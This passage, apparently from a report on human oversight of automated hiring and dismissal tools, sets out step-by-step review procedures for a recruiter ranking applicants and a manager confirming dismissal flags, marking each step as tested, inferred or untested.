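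The audit must not deprive a real applicant of an interview. If two invented applicants appear among the top 20, the recruiter should see 22 files, so that 20 are from real applicants, and the auditor should remove the invented ones before anyone fills the eight interview places. The employer should never attach a deliberately wrong recommendation to a live application. Using closed vacancies is safer still, but recruiters may remember them.

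Planting a false dismissal flag on a real employee as a test would be hard to justify, and managers would immediately notice an invented member of their own team. Testing managers therefore requires separate exercises with invented employees. The managers will know that these are tests, so they will probably catch more false flags than they would at work.

### A procedure for the recruiter with 200 ranked applicants

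In case 2, a recruiter opens only the 20 top-ranked files and picks eight people. Under the procedure below, she reads 80 files, which takes six hours and 40 minutes at five minutes each, plus time to resolve disagreements. In both tables, "tested" means researchers compared the step with an alternative, "inferred" means it follows from arithmetic or related evidence, and "untested" means it rests mainly on judgment.

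| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the job's requirements in terms that a reader can check in a file | Inferred | Wrong advice seemed to do less damage in experiments where its errors were easier to see |
| 2. Train the recruiter on automation bias, with examples of the tool's mistakes | Tested outside employment | Training on automation bias reduced the wrong instructions students followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six |
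| 3. Mix the top 20 files with 20 random files from the other 180 and 40 from the 260 rejected, and hide all scores | Inferred | Reading only the top 20 cannot reveal wrongly rejected applicants |
| 4. Have her record a decision on each file before she sees its score | Tested outside employment | Forcing steps helped people reject wrong advice, without a clear gain in overall accuracy |
| 5. Reveal the scores, and ask for a short reason whether she agrees or disagrees | Inferred | People accepted more errors when only disagreeing took extra work |
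| 6. Delay rejections until she finishes, and read more files from any group where she found good applicants | Untested | The sample estimates how many others the system missed |
| 7. Plant known errors across several vacancies | Untested in hiring | The audit estimates *h* and *w* |

This leaves 380 scored applicants whose files nobody has opened. Reading them at the same pace would take nearly 32 more hours, which an employer has to pay for if it wants a human decision about each applicant. Otherwise it should treat those rejections as automated and offer any notices and reviews the law requires.

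### A procedure for the dismissal flag

In case 4, a manager confirms a dismissal flag within a minute. Having him judge the employee before he learns of the flag is difficult because the request for a review reveals it. The employer can hide the flag by also asking him for the same assessment of a few employees whom the tool did not flag.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make sure that nothing happens to the employee unless the manager acts | Inferred | A flag that takes effect automatically makes dismissal the default |
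| 2. Ask the manager to assess her and some unflagged colleagues before he sees any flags | Deciding first tested outside employment; the disguise untested | The meal experiment tested deciding first, but only with online workers |
| 3. Give him the figures behind the flag, with her leave dates and any changes in her accounts or targets | Inferred | Explanations help more when people can easily check them |
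| 4. Let her see the figures and respond before he decides | Untested as a way to catch errors | She may know facts missing from the data, and a hearing has value in itself |
| 5. Have him record what he checked and why he would dismiss her without the flag | Accountability tested, with mixed results | It helped students in a flight simulator, but a notice about responsibility did not help in hiring |
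| 6. Have a second manager review the file without seeing his conclusion, and let either stop the dismissal | Inferred | A second student did not help in the flight task, but separate reviews could catch more wrongful dismissals |
| 7. Give managers regular exercises with invented employees and known errors | Untested | Reactor operators take annual tests, but no trial cited here used such exercises for dismissals |

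If this takes three hours per flag, an employer with 40 flags a year will need 120 hours, or about three working weeks. That is far more than 40 one-minute confirmations would take, but manageable for most employers large enough to have 40 flags. An employee whose sales fell because she was on leave would have two chances to avoid a wrongful dismissal before the second manager opened her file. The first manager would see her leave dates at step 3, and if somebody had left them out, she could tell him at step 4.
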